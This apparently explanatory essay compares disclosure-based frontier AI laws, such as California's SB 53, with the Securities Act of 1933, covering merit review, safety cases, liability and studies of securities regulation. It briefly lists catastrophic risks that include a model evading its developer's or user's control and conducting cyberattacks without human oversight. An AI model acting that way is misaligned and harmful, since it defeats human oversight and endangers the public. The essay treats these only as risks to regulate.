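# Disclosure or Approval for Frontier AI Releases: Lessons from the Securities Act of 1933

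## What is the choice between disclosure and merit review?

The Securities Act of 1933 is the United States federal law on selling new shares and bonds to the public. A company that wants to raise money must tell buyers everything important about itself and its offer, but it may then sell even a poor investment to anyone willing to buy it. Since 2025, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that work in much the same way for the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. The developer publishes what it has done to find and limit the gravest dangers, then releases the model without anyone's permission. Would such rules protect people from dangerous AI as the 1933 Act protected investors from bad securities?

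In both the securities and frontier AI markets, the seller knows far more than anyone outside the company, and the government can require the seller to publish information instead of judging the product itself. But investors are an unusual audience for disclosure because they have professionals to read for them, can decline to buy, and are risking their own money.

### One company, two rules

Disclosure regulation requires a seller to publish specified information and lets others decide whether to buy or use the product. American lawmakers often use it. In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues count hundreds of such laws, on matters from food labels to government ethics. Under merit review, an official decides whether a security is fair or sound enough to be sold at all.

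Suppose a small company earned ten cents a share last year and is now losing customers. Its shares do not yet trade anywhere. The founders want to sell stock to the public at five dollars a share and keep a special class of shares with extra votes for themselves. The federal rule requires them to disclose all of this in the prospectus, the document that goes to buyers. Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency in charge, may ask for clearer or fuller wording, but they will not ask whether five dollars is a sensible price. The SEC's *Filing Review Process* (2019) states that the staff do not evaluate the merits of a transaction or decide whether an investment is suitable for any investor. When the staff have no more comments, the sale can go ahead.

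In a merit review state, an official could block the same founders' sale, however frank their prospectus. The SEC (1997), in a report to Congress, listed the rules that such states commonly applied. One capped the price at 25 times earnings where the stock had no established market, and the founders' price of five dollars is 50 times earnings. Another barred unequal voting rights unless preferential dividend or liquidation terms came with them. The founders would have to halve the price and give up their extra votes, or sell somewhere else.

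About 40 states applied merit review in 1997, some much more strictly than others. They required disclosure as well. A 1996 federal law had already exempted nationally traded securities from state review.

For AI, the counterpart of merit review is approval before release, meaning that a developer may not release a model until an authority permits it. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) covers three points at which approval could be required: before training, before a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model, which anyone can then copy and run), and before it offers access over the internet. It cites aircraft certification, drug approval and nuclear licensing as precedents. These differ from merit review in whom they protect. The state securities official asked whether an offer was fair to the people who might buy it. An aviation regulator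 also has to consider the people under the flight path, and an AI regulator would mostly be considering people who could be harmed by a model without using it.

California's law does not require approval before release. The federal position is less clear. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*, described a White House framework as de facto licensing. The administration had not published the framework by mid-October 2026, so it was unclear even which models it covered.

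### Which models and which harms

The phrase "frontier AI" entered the policy debate as a term for potentially dangerous models. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, used it for highly capable general-purpose models that could have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. They conceded that this definition was too loose for a statute, since nobody can reliably predict which models will have such abilities, and suggested starting with models that took a very large amount of computing power to train.

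Legislators took the suggestion. SB 53, the California statute whose text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later rounds of training. Anyone who has trained such a model, or started to, is a frontier developer, and those with more than $500 million in annual revenue are large frontier developers, which have heavier duties. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, also uses 10^26. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a proposal from the developer of the Claude models, would set the threshold at 10^25 and add tests of company size. A computing threshold is easy to write down, but it is only an indirect measure of what a model can do. Anderljung and colleagues themselves recognized that better data and algorithms can produce a leading model with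 less computing.

The harms these laws have in view are narrow and very large. SB 53 calls them catastrophic risks, and a risk qualifies only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than a billion dollars of damage to property. The incident must also come about in one of these ways:

- The model gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
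- With no meaningful human oversight, the model carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes biased decisions, bad medical advice and everyday fraud, though other laws may cover them. It varies slightly between texts. California's definition covers cyberattacks that a model conducts largely on its own, while the FRONTIER Act would also count help with making a cyber weapon, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office (2026). Anthropic also includes AI that automates AI research, because it could make the other risks worse.

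Part of the dispute is how real these dangers are. Guha and colleagues, writing about the models of 2023, doubted that chatbots would help a would-be bioterrorist much, and showed that Wikipedia gave substantially similar pointers. SB 53 addresses that objection by excluding information that is available elsewhere in much the same form. The doubt also looks weaker now for cyber risks, because in 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser.

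### Framework, system card, safety case

Developers write several kinds of safety documents, and two of them can be complete and accurate even if no one has shown that the model is safe.

A frontier AI framework is a company's standing account of how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk across its frontier models. A system card accompanies a particular model and describes its abilities, the developer's tests and the safeguards in place. SB 53 requires a "transparency report" with each new model, which can take the form of a system card. A large developer's report must also summarise its risk assessments, their results and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) distinguish public documents such as system cards from the periodic reports that developers send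 to regulators about models they use only in-house.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. For example, a model might be able to help someone make a pathogen. A developer might promise in its framework to test every new model for this ability and to add filters if the results cross some threshold. It would then report in the system card that the new model crossed the threshold and that the filters are on. In a safety case, it would have to argue that the release is acceptably safe with the filters on, and give evidence that the tests would have caught the ability, that the filters stop nearly all attempts at misuse, and that users cannot easily get round them. Someone then has to accept or reject the argument.

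This is why safety cases usually appear in proposals for approval. Regulators already require them from the builders and operators of nuclear power plants. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) sets out a staged approach in which developers first notify the government of large training runs, later submit a structured case that a run is acceptably safe, and perhaps eventually need a regulator's consent before they begin. A developer could publish a safety case under a pure disclosure law, but SB 53 does not require one. *California's Disclosure Gambit*, a Stanford Law School essay on that statute, chiefly criticizes it for requiring companies to describe what they do about catastrophic risk but not to prove that it works. The statute also does not forbid the release of a model that fails its developer's own tests.

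### What each side claims

Opponents of merit review have a favourite example in Apple, which Massachusetts barred from selling shares there when the company first went public in 1980. Paul Atkins, later chairman of the SEC, told the story in a passage that appears in Marginal Revolution's *When is a new financial product "too risky"?* (2010), and asked what would have happened if federal officials had held the same power over the whole country. (Atkins says the state objected to the risk; according to course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, it objected to the price.) This is one case, chosen because the official turned out to be so wrong, and it doesn't show how many bad offerings the same officials stopped. The more serious objection is one of principle: an official who can refuse a sale can pick winners, and may pick them badly or for the wrong reasons, whereas disclosure lets people who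 have the facts choose for themselves.

Critics of AI licensing raise the same worry. Londono (2026) warned in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* that the government's power to punish AI companies already has few clear limits and puts constitutionally protected expression at risk. Adam Thierer wrote in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that demands for central management of AI follow a long line of similar demands about earlier technologies.

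A more practical argument for disclosure is that it requires less of the government. Guha and colleagues point out that an agency can demand all "material" information without understanding in detail how a model works, whereas an agency that sets binding standards must know what to put in them. Legislators can also agree on disclosure more easily. Those who would never agree to ban police use of facial recognition might still agree that the public should know about it.

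California has considered both approaches. SB 1047 would have prohibited the release of models that failed defined safety tests, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. He then convened an expert group, whose report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), favoured a "trust but verify" approach based on transparency. California Assembly staff described the bill that followed, SB 53, as "very light-touch" and much narrower than SB 1047. Disclosure still has supporters in Congress. Gold (2026), in *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*, reported on a measure that the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, would enforce.

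Supporters of approval argue that disclosure cannot stop an informed buyer from wanting a dangerous product. A business may read in a system card that a model is unusually good at breaking into computers, conclude that the risk falls mostly on other people, and sign up. A criminal may want the model for that very ability. In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues, who included researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, listed licences as an option, partly because a model's abilities are hard to stop from spreading once they are out. Nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded, whereas a shareholder who learns bad news late can at least sell.

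The most prominent person to move from supporting disclosure to supporting approval is Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei explained that in 2023 and 2024 the company could see that serious risks might come but not what form they would take. Rules written then might have imposed pointless work and missed the real dangers, so Anthropic backed transparency laws, partly to gather evidence for better rules. By June 2026 Amodei thought the dangers were definite enough for the government to have the power to block or reverse a release, as it can with an unsafe aircraft. Amodei runs a company that such a law would govern, and Guha and colleagues caution that licensing can protect powerful incumbents from competition. But the proposal makes some concessions to opponents of approval by limiting the blocking power to four named risks and adding protections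 against political favouritism.

Some bills mix the two. The FRONTIER Act would combine publication, government-licensed private assessors, and temporary orders to suspend a model. Most releases under it would still not need anyone's approval.

### What the analogy needs

Amodei's early case for transparency was about informing lawmakers. The 1933 Act relies on a different mechanism, in which published facts protect the people who read them. For that to carry over to frontier AI, three things have to hold:

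1. The readers can understand the information.
2. The readers can act on it.
3. The harm falls on those who decide.

The first two come from Guha and colleagues' explanation of why disclosure suits securities. Few shareholders work through a prospectus. Analysts do it for them, and the results reach everyone else through the share price, which is a simple signal. Investors can respond by choosing among many other securities, and shareholders with money and good lawyers can sue a company that has lied or left something out. Guha and colleagues raise the possibility that these circumstances, more than disclosure itself, explain much of the success.

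The third condition, that losses fall on the people who chose the risk, is easier to overlook because securities mostly meet it already. If the small company with the five-dollar shares fails, the people who bought them lose five dollars a share. They had the facts and chose to take the risk, which is a large part of why it is tolerable for the law to allow the sale of a bad investment. The condition can fail even in finance. In 2008, losses on mortgage securities spread to people who had never bought one.

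SB 53's definitions for frontier AI count deaths and injuries whether or not the victims ever used the model. A hospital whose computers go down in an AI-driven attack may have no connection with the developer. Even if its managers had read and understood the whole system card on the day it came out, they would have had no way to decline the release.

The conditions also differ in how fully they can be repaired. If readers cannot follow a technical document, experts may learn to interpret it for them. If readers cannot act on it, a legislature can give them a right to sue or give an agency the power to step in. Clearer writing cannot repair the third condition, because the people reading the document are not the people at risk.

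## How does the Securities Act of 1933 work?

Before 1933, the states regulated the sale of securities, at first by requiring official approval. Kansas passed the first broad statute in 1911. A company that wanted to sell securities there needed a permit from the bank commissioner, who could refuse one if the company's plan looked unfair to investors or unlikely to pay them a fair return. Other states then passed their own "blue sky" laws, supposedly named after promoters who would have sold building lots in the sky.

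These laws did not prevent enormous losses. A House committee estimated in 1933 that half of the $50 billion in securities sold in the decade after the First World War had proved worthless. William O. Douglas, a Yale law professor who later chaired the SEC, argued in *Protecting the Investor* (1934) that each state had power only within its own borders, while the securities business operated nationwide. He did not think the state laws' failure discredited official control itself.

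### Congress chooses disclosure

In March 1933, the month he became president, Franklin D. Roosevelt asked Congress for a law that would make sellers reveal every important fact about a new issue of securities (*Message to Congress on Federal Supervision of Investment Securities*, 1933). He wanted to add "let the seller also beware" to the old rule that the buyer must beware. He also ruled out any federal action that people might take as a guarantee that a security would hold its value or earn a profit. Roosevelt's *White House Statement on Securities Legislation* (1933) outlined a scheme in which a company would have to file information with the Federal Trade Commission before it could sell securities, and would face criminal penalties if the information was untrue.

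The idea owed much to Louis Brandeis, a Supreme Court justice by 1933, whose 1914 book *Other People's Money* popularized the saying that sunlight is the best of disinfectants. Brandeis specifically suggested requiring bankers to tell investors how much commission they were taking, much as the food laws required manufacturers to list ingredients but did not guarantee that the food was good.

Huston Thompson, a former chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, drafted the first bill in Congress and modeled it largely on Britain's Companies Act. Time's *Caveat Venditor* described it as a measure to compel publicity, with up to five years in jail for crooked promoters. But the Senate's bill also included merit review, which would have let the federal government choose which companies could issue securities, according to *The Administrative Origins of Mandatory Disclosure* (Platt, 2024). Congress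 instead passed a rival bill that required only disclosure, which James Landis helped draft while working under the Harvard law professor Felix Frankfurter.

One reason was the size of the agency that the alternative would require. Platt recounts that Representative Wolverton told the House that judging the worth of securities would take "a vast and extensive bureau of investigation" to appraise property, value patents and estimate the prospects of every kind of business. Douglas and Bates (1933), in *The Federal Securities Act of 1933*, gave another reason, which more staff would not have addressed. They argued that the state should not pronounce an investment sound, because competition, new inventions and the business cycle would ruin many honest companies and nobody could say in advance which ones.

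Both arguments are about the difficulty of forecasting profits, so they apply to AI only to the extent that judging whether a model is safe resembles judging whether a company will prosper.

### From filing to sale

To see how the system Congress set up works, suppose that the company with the five-dollar shares, here called Calder, wants to sell two million new shares for $10 million. Suppose also that a customer who provides a third of its sales has just given notice that it is leaving.

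Under U.S. Congress' *Securities Act of 1933* (1933), Calder may not offer the shares to the public until it has filed a registration statement. After filing, it may make offers, but it may not complete a sale until the statement takes effect. Congress has since relaxed these rules slightly for companies with annual revenue below roughly a billion dollars. They may gauge interest from large institutional investors before filing. They may also show the SEC's staff a confidential draft of the statement, provided that they file it publicly at least 15 days before they start presenting the offering to investors.

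A schedule to the Act and the Commission's rules determine what goes into the registration statement. The SEC Historical Society's *431 Days* describes the original requirement as detailed corporate financial information, both current and historical. Calder must also describe its business, important contracts, main shareholders and plans for the money. Its chief executive, its heads of finance and accounting and a majority of its directors must sign the statement, and its outside auditor must consent in writing to being named. This allows a disappointed buyer to sue any of them.

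On paper, the registration statement takes effect automatically on the twentieth day after filing unless the Commission intervenes. The House committee, in a report that Platt quotes, expected officials to use the interval only for "a preliminary check-up of any obvious departures" from the law. The fixed date would let companies and their bankers plan a sale with some confidence.

The system never worked that way in practice. When the Act took effect in July 1933, companies filed many registration statements with the Federal Trade Commission, which administered the law until Congress created the SEC in 1934. A staff of about a dozen read the statements, found them all materially deficient and recommended formal proceedings against every one. The head of the division, Baldwin Bane, instead had the staff write to each company, list the faults and invite it to correct them.

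The letters might leave a company only a few days to make its corrections. Bane found a solution in the statute, under which any amendment before the effective date restarts the 20 days, so the staff invited companies to file a trivial "delaying amendment" and, if necessary, another. Once a company had fixed the faults, the Commission would bring the effective date forward, which lawyers call acceleration. In 1933 Congress had considered giving officials that discretion and decided against it, but in 1940 it wrote acceleration into the Act.

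Letters soon became routine. Platt cites figures showing that fewer than 4 percent of the statements that took effect between 1946 and 1951 had gone through without one. More than 280 lawyers, accountants and other professionals now review the statements. They call their letters comment letters, and since 2004 the SEC has published them along with the companies' replies.

So Calder will probably wait longer than 20 days. The staff might notice how much of Calder's revenue comes from one customer and ask about the contract. Calder would then amend the statement to disclose that the customer is leaving, and the Commission would make it effective on the day Calder wants to sell. But the staff rely mainly on what Calder tells them, and if the draft had been vague about customers, they might never have asked. Douglas and Bates warned in 1933 that officials could never know the internal affairs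 of thousands of companies well enough to test every detail, and that the review would at best catch flagrant abuses.

If Calder refuses to correct a material fault, the Commission can issue a refusal order or a stop order. It can issue a refusal order before the effective date if the statement is materially incomplete or inaccurate on its face. It can issue a stop order at any time, even after sales begin, if the statement contains a material falsehood or omits a material fact. Before issuing either order, it must give Calder notice and the chance of a hearing. Officials can also examine Calder's books and question its managers under oath to decide whether a stop order is justified, and obstructing this examination is a ground for one.

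A stop order suspends the registration until the company amends it. The U.S. Congress directed the Commission to lift the order once the company has made the required corrections, however bad they make the company look. Suppose Calder writes that its largest customer is leaving, that it has no replacement and that it may run out of money within a year. Those disclosures give the Commission no ground for a stop order, and Calder can sell shares to anyone still willing to pay five dollars.

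The Commission seldom issues a stop order. According to figures that Platt cites, companies filed 32,312 registration statements between 1955 and 1971, and the Commission issued stop orders against only 66 of them. Companies withdrew another 546 after receiving a comment letter. Presumably, some of these companies had hoped to sell their securities by leaving something out and lost interest once they had to disclose it.

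Buyers receive the prospectus, which contains most of the registration statement without the supporting documents. It must reach them no later than the shares do. In practice, most buyers decide based on a preliminary version, which circulates while the staff are still reviewing the filing.

### Who answers for a false statement

Suppose instead that Calder says nothing about the departing customer, the staff miss it, and all two million shares sell at five dollars. Three months later the news comes out and the price falls to two dollars.

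Section 11 lets the buyers sue. They have to show that the registration statement contained a material falsehood or omitted a material fact that it needed to include. They do not have to show that anyone meant to deceive them. They also do not have to show that they relied on the statement, unless they bought after Calder had published a full year of later earnings, and even then they do not have to show that they read it. A buyer who already knew the truth cannot recover.

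A buyer who paid five dollars a share and sold at two has lost three. If the defendants can prove that a general drop in the market caused one dollar of that loss, the buyer recovers the other two. Across the whole issue, that would come to $4 million. Nobody can recover more than the original offering price.

The people whom buyers can sue have different defences:

| Defendant | What it can plead |
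|---|---|
| Calder, as issuer | Neither good faith nor care is a defence |
| Directors and officers who signed | They investigated reasonably and believed the statement; for audited figures, they had no reasonable ground for doubt |
| Underwriter, the bank that sells the issue | The same; its damages normally stop at the total price of the shares it underwrote |
| Auditor | It investigated reasonably and believed the figures it certified; it does not answer for the rest |

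Congress defined "reasonable" as the care that a prudent person takes in managing their own property. Defendants must prove that they met this standard. Most of them are each liable for the whole sum, though outside directors have some protection. If Calder has gone bankrupt, investors who bought its securities can therefore still pursue the underwriter.

This was a large change from the ordinary law of fraud, under which a buyer had to prove that the seller knew the statement was false or was reckless about it, that the buyer had relied on it, and that it had caused the loss. Douglas and Bates called these requirements almost insurmountable, but they also thought the original Section 11 went too far the other way. Suppose a security was issued at $100, and someone later bought it at $50 and sold it at $25 after the price fell for reasons unrelated to the registration statement. As they read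 the 1933 text, that buyer could still recover $25 if the statement contained any material falsehood. Congress amended the section in 1934 so that defendants could subtract losses that had other causes.

Douglas expected Section 11 to protect investors mainly through fear rather than compensation, since few people would spend a thousand dollars on a lawsuit to recover a thousand dollars. As he put it: "Real protection is afforded investors by scaring other people." Gatekeepers have the most reason to be scared. They are outside parties whose participation a seller needs and who are liable for what they vouch for. Calder's managers may be tempted to hide the lost customer because the sale will save their company. The underwriter stands to earn a few hundred thousand dollars in fees but could owe several million in damages, so it has good reason to ask for the customer contracts and telephone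 the customers. Calder can't easily do without the underwriter, and it can't supply certified accounts without an auditor.

Congress relied on private auditors deliberately. At the Senate hearings, in an exchange that Platt reproduces, one senator asked whether a government agency should check the figures instead. The accounting profession's witness said this would take too many people to be practical. The senator then asked about hiring five or six hundred of the profession's own auditors. The witness doubted that they would leave their practices for the government, and warned that Washington would need more buildings to house them. The profession had an obvious interest in that answer, but under the system Congress chose, companies paid for much of the checking, and auditors could be sued for doing it badly.

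Douglas worried that this arrangement might make careful people refuse to serve, since liability for a mistake could ruin them. Bolder or poorer people would then take their places, or charge heavily for the risk. He was also uneasy that small dealers with no connection to a company would have the same duty to investigate as the bank that had organized the issue. But he admitted that nine months of experience was too little to prove how the Act was affecting business.

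Section 12 covers the seller's dealings with a particular buyer. If Calder sells shares before the registration statement takes effect, its buyers can return them and demand their money back with interest, even if everything they read was true. They have the same remedy against someone who sells to them with a misleading prospectus or sales talk, unless the seller can prove that it did not know the statements were misleading and could not have found out with reasonable care. Deliberate violations can also lead to fines and up to five years in prison under Section 24.

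Under Section 23, neither an effective registration statement nor the absence of a stop order means that the Commission has found the statement accurate or approved the security. Telling a buyer otherwise is illegal, so a broker who says that Calder must be sound because the SEC let it through is breaking the law, even if the broker believes it. Roosevelt had reasonably worried about this confusion in his message to Congress, since a filing that has been through weeks of official review can easily look endorsed.

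### Where judgments of merit survived

The 1933 Act left the states' merit laws in place, so for the next six decades a company could meet the federal requirements and still be barred from selling its shares in a state, as Apple was in Massachusetts in 1980. The 1996 exemption, in Section 18, ended most of that conflict by barring states from imposing conditions "based on the merits" on securities that a national exchange lists or has authorized for listing. Massachusetts could not block an exchange-listed Apple on the merits today. States can still pursue fraud, and Calder, whose shares are not traded, would still have to satisfy the merit law of any state that has one and where it wanted to sell them to the public.

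Calder might avoid state merit review by applying to list on an exchange, but exchanges conduct a private form of merit review. They commonly set minimums for share price, market value and number of shareholders, and some of their tests cover earnings or assets. Their standards differ from those of the states. For example, the extra votes that Calder's founders want to keep would trouble a strict state official, but the main American exchanges accept unequal voting rights that are in place when a company first lists.

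A company can also avoid registration by selling securities in a private offering, where the test applies to the buyer. Such companies often sell only to "accredited investors". The U.S. Congress included banks, insurance companies and similar institutions in this group, and let the Commission add people based on factors such as wealth, financial sophistication and experience. Everyone else is largely excluded, however much they have read about the investment. Landis later wrote that the federal government had not been concerned with sales to insurance companies and experienced investors, provided they were spending their own money, because officials could hardly match such buyers' sophistication.

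Congress has even put a little merit regulation into the Act. Some companies sell very cheap stock when their only business plan is to merge with a firm they have not yet identified. Full disclosure would not help their investors much, because these companies have almost nothing to disclose. The Commission may restrict how they use the money they raise and may give their shareholders a right to a refund.

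The comment letters are harder to classify. Officially, the staff ask only for better disclosure. But they also used the letters to demand corrections of immaterial faults, although the statute's formal remedies apply only to material ones. Platt describes how Jerome Frank, an SEC chairman of the period, tried and failed to make the staff "ease up on picayune deficiencies". Landis, another former chairman, called the procedure an "extra-legal development".

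The staff have power because a company usually wants to sell on a particular day, while the market is favourable, and needs the Commission to accelerate the effective date to do so. In deciding whether to accelerate, the Commission may consider the public interest and the protection of investors, which are broad terms. A company in a hurry will usually comply with a request rather than argue about whether it is lawful. Platt finds that many people came to believe the staff were approving and rejecting offerings on their merits, and that this was occasionally true. Even so, this power is much weaker than the one the Senate's bill would have created, because a determined company could refuse the staff's requests, let the 20 days run and leave the Commission to prove a material falsehood.

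### Could investors use what they were given?

The best-known early criticism of the Act came from people who wanted stronger regulation. Douglas and Bates wrote in December 1933 that even the whole truth about a security could not be explained simply enough to make investors discriminating. Three months later, Douglas argued more bluntly that the investors who most needed help would get little from balance sheets and contracts, because they lacked the training or intelligence to use them or were too intent on a quick profit to care. Experienced investors, he wrote, would find the documents useful but could manage without them.

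Douglas gave the standard reply in the same article, and Guha and colleagues still give it for securities: experts read the documents, and their judgment reaches everyone else through the market price. People who want advice can also get it from those who have read the documents. Disclosure also deters some frauds, regardless of readers' skill, because the promoter would have to describe them in a public document.

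Douglas expected the reply to hold "whenever there is a broad market", a condition that later summaries often omit. This is plausible for a large company with many analysts and active trading, but Calder has no market price when it first sells its shares. Its buyers depend on the price that Calder and its underwriter have set, and on whether large investors with their own analysts will pay it. If the issue is too small to interest those investors, small buyers may be almost as exposed as before, apart from having the right to sue.

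Douglas also thought the Act had its priorities backwards. A big, complicated business would struggle to describe itself adequately in a registration statement, while a new gold mine or oil well venture could register honestly and accurately with little trouble, and such ventures had produced many of the worst losses. He also complained that the facts in a registration statement would be out of date within months and that the Act required no later reports. Congress addressed this in the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, which required regular reports from companies with exchange-listed securities.

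In 1934, Douglas himself preferred to control access to the market by having industry bodies approve or reject new securities under government supervision. He conceded that a federal agency with such powers would be larger and more complex than any the country had known. Congress did not create one, and when Douglas became chairman of the SEC in 1937, he took charge of the disclosure system instead.

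## Did disclosure work for securities, and did merit review do better?

Economists have tested the securities laws since the 1960s and still disagree about whether they helped investors. An article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, concluded that eight decades of federal regulation had produced no definitive answer. Part of the difficulty is that "working" could mean reducing fraud, making prices more accurate, or giving buyers better returns, and the laws could have done one without the others.

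Suppose that Calder comes to market alongside a sound company of the same size. Calder is losing its largest customer, so its shares are worth $2, while the sound company's are worth $5. Without disclosure, buyers can't tell the two apart. Wary buyers pay $3.50 for either, gain $1.50 a share on one, lose $1.50 on the other and break even overall. Once both companies have to tell the truth, buyers pay $5 for the sound company and $2 for Calder, and they break even again. Both prices are now right, so the sound company no longer has to sell its shares too cheaply. The spread of buyers' returns has narrowed, but their average return hasn't changed. It would have risen only if buyers had been gullible and had paid $5 for both before disclosure.

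### Did buyers earn more?

In the best-known test, *Public Regulation of the Securities Markets*, Stigler (1964) compared average returns on new issues of industrial stock from 1923 to 1928, before the Act, with those from 1949 to 1955, when the SEC was well established. He followed their prices for five years and divided each by the market average to remove the effect of general booms and slumps. In the results for common stock below, 80 means that the average new issue had fallen 20 percent relative to the market since its sale. The spread is the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual issues differed from the average.

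| Years after issue | 1923–28 average | 1923–28 spread | 1949–55 average | 1949–55 spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81.9 | 43.7 | 81.6 | 23.9 |
| 2 | 65.1 | 46.7 | 73.3 | 27.7 |
| 3 | 56.2 | 43.7 | 72.6 | 31.0 |
| 4 | 52.8 | 48.5 | 71.9 | 30.9 |
| 5 | 58.5 | 65.1 | 69.6 | 38.9 |

New issues were a poor buy in both periods, and equally poor after one year. The later issues then did better, and the difference was statistically significant in the third and fourth years. Stigler discounted this difference because a third of the earlier issues dated from 1928, and those companies may not have had time to establish themselves before the Depression. When he gave each year of issue equal weight, the difference was no longer statistically significant. He also thought the first year mattered most for speculative stocks, because after that buyers could judge a company on its record. He had grave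 doubts whether the SEC "has saved the purchasers of new issues one dollar", once the costs of regulation were taken into account.

That conclusion is stronger than his data justify. Nobody in the 1950s was selling comparable stock outside the federal rules, so Stigler had to compare two eras a generation apart. His samples also left out small issues, because their prices were hard to find. He did check fifteen small common and preferred issues from 1923. The small common stocks had done much worse than the large ones over the first three years, though only the first-year difference was statistically significant. If promoters of small issues were the ones deceiving buyers, Stigler tested the Act on the part of the market where it was least needed. He also guessed at the cost of registration, putting it at perhaps 5 percent of an issue's value.

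Irwin Friend and Edward Herman replied to Stigler the same year. *The Information Content of Corporate Earnings* (Binz and Graham, 2022) places them among the writers who blamed sample selection for the apparent lack of benefit and counted lower risk as a gain for investors. Stigler's own table gives them some support, since the later issues had the higher average in every year after the first and a smaller spread throughout.

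Stigler found the narrower spread "most puzzling". Taken at face value, it meant that the SEC had eliminated unusually good issues along with unusually bad ones. He preferred another explanation, that fewer young companies were selling stock. Of 53 common stock issues between 1923 and 1927, 38 came from companies less than three years old, compared with six of 26 between 1949 and 1954. A third possibility, illustrated by the two-company example above, is that better information removed the large surprises in both directions. Stigler's data cannot show which of these happened. The difference matters because investors gain if they are better informed, but may lose if promising young companies stay out of the market.

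Jackson (2024) describes Stigler's article as a turning point in academic opinion of the SEC, and other economists soon took up the question. Gregg Jarrell studied new issues from 1926 onwards, which brought the comparison closer in time to the Act. According to a summary on the Cato Institute's website, Jarrell's 1981 paper gave evidence that the Act had not helped buyers and had no useful effect in the 1930s. But Binz and Graham report that Jarrell also found fewer bond defaults after the Act. Companies may have become more honest about their debts, or riskier companies may no longer have been able to sell bonds to the public.

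In *Mandated Disclosure, Stock Returns, and the 1964 Securities Acts Amendments* (2005), Greenstone, Oyer and Vissing-Jorgensen argue that neither Stigler nor Jarrell could separate the law's effect from other shocks that hit every company at once. C. W. Chow tried to avoid this problem in 1983 by studying how markets reacted to news that made the securities acts more likely to pass. Share prices fell and bond prices rose. If investors were right, the laws would cost shareholders money and make lenders safer. Greenstone and colleagues warn that Chow's sample was too small to support a general conclusion.

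### Did prices become more accurate?

In *The Effect of the 1933 Securities Act on Investor Information* (1989), Carol Simon looked at the spread of returns for new issues. She treated an abnormal return, one far above or below what the market would predict, as a measure of how badly the first buyers had misjudged the stock. She expected the Act to matter most where information had been most expensive to obtain, so she took account of whether a company had sold stock before and whether a third party had appraised it.

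Simon found that before the Act, investors already held rational expectations in markets where information was easy to get. After the Act, the forecast errors for new issues were significantly smaller, as the two-company example predicts for wary buyers. This is the best statistical evidence that the 1933 Act achieved its main purpose of improving the information available to buyers of new securities. But Simon's comparison spans the worst years of the Depression, and like Stigler's, it makes it hard to tell whether buyers were better informed or the companies were safer.

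Other scholars doubt that there was much left to disclose. Paul Mahoney, a law professor, pointed out in a 2015 book that the New York Stock Exchange had its own disclosure rules in the 1920s, and called the stories about poor disclosure before the Act "demonstrably wrong", according to the Legal History Blog (2018). Horton tested this in *In Defense of a Federally Mandated Disclosure System*, a study of 25 prospectuses from before the Act, and sided with Congress, which had found that companies were not telling buyers enough. The sample is small, and a thin prospectus does not prove that buyers had no other source of information. Still, exchange rules could not have helped buyers of unlisted stocks.

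Mahoney and Mei's *Mandatory vs. contractual disclosure in securities markets* tested the claim with market data, using documents that exchange-listed companies filed under the 1933 and 1934 Acts between 1933 and 1935. If a filing contained new information, it should have affected trading, for example by raising volume or changing the gap between dealers' buying and selling prices. Mahoney and Mei found almost no sign of this. In another version of the study, they found that the same companies' share prices moved and trading was unusually heavy when the companies announced earnings, which showed that the method could detect real news. The additional facts in the new filings mainly concerned managers' pay and company ownership, and investors seem not to have cared much about them, at least when valuing the shares.

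This result applies only to companies that already had to meet the New York Stock Exchange's requirements, and can't be extended to a new mine selling shares by post. It is evidence that a legal duty adds little where a private body has already imposed most of it. It also covers only the reaction to the first filings, not any improvement in the honesty of later earnings announcements.

Binz and Graham looked for that improvement by studying the regular reports that the 1934 Act required. They collected the dates on which the Wall Street Journal printed companies' earnings between 1930 and 1938, and measured how share prices moved in the three days around each announcement. Then they split the companies by whether their published accounts had included sales figures before the Act. About 38 percent had left sales out, so they had more to change than the rest.

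The first test used the profits of an imaginary investor who knew in advance which companies would report higher earnings, bought their shares and bet against the others. Such an investor would earn more when announcements gave the market more new information. After the Act, these profits rose among the companies that had withheld sales figures and fell among the others, and the difference between the two changes was 1.09 percentage points per announcement. The second test measured how far prices moved for an earnings surprise of a given size. The response grew by about 42 percent for the companies that had withheld sales figures and hardly changed for the rest, apparently because investors were taking the first group's earnings more seriously.

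The timing suggests that the extra facts were not the main reason for the stronger response. It appeared in 1935, the first year under the new regime, when 31 percent of the sample still did not publish sales. That share had been 40 percent in 1934 and was down to 6 percent by 1938. The effect was also stronger in the mining industry, which the SEC pursued hardest, and for companies with headquarters in states where it brought more cases. Binz and Graham therefore suspect that enforcement explains much of the effect, though they cannot separate it from the reporting rules. If they are right, a legislature that copied the disclosure rules without the enforcement would leave out the more effective part of the regime.

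The comparison also has weaknesses. Companies chose whether to withhold sales figures, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, although investors' responses to them had followed similar paths before 1935. The study covered only companies on the New York Stock Exchange, and it did not try to measure the costs of informative earnings reports.

### Was there less fraud?

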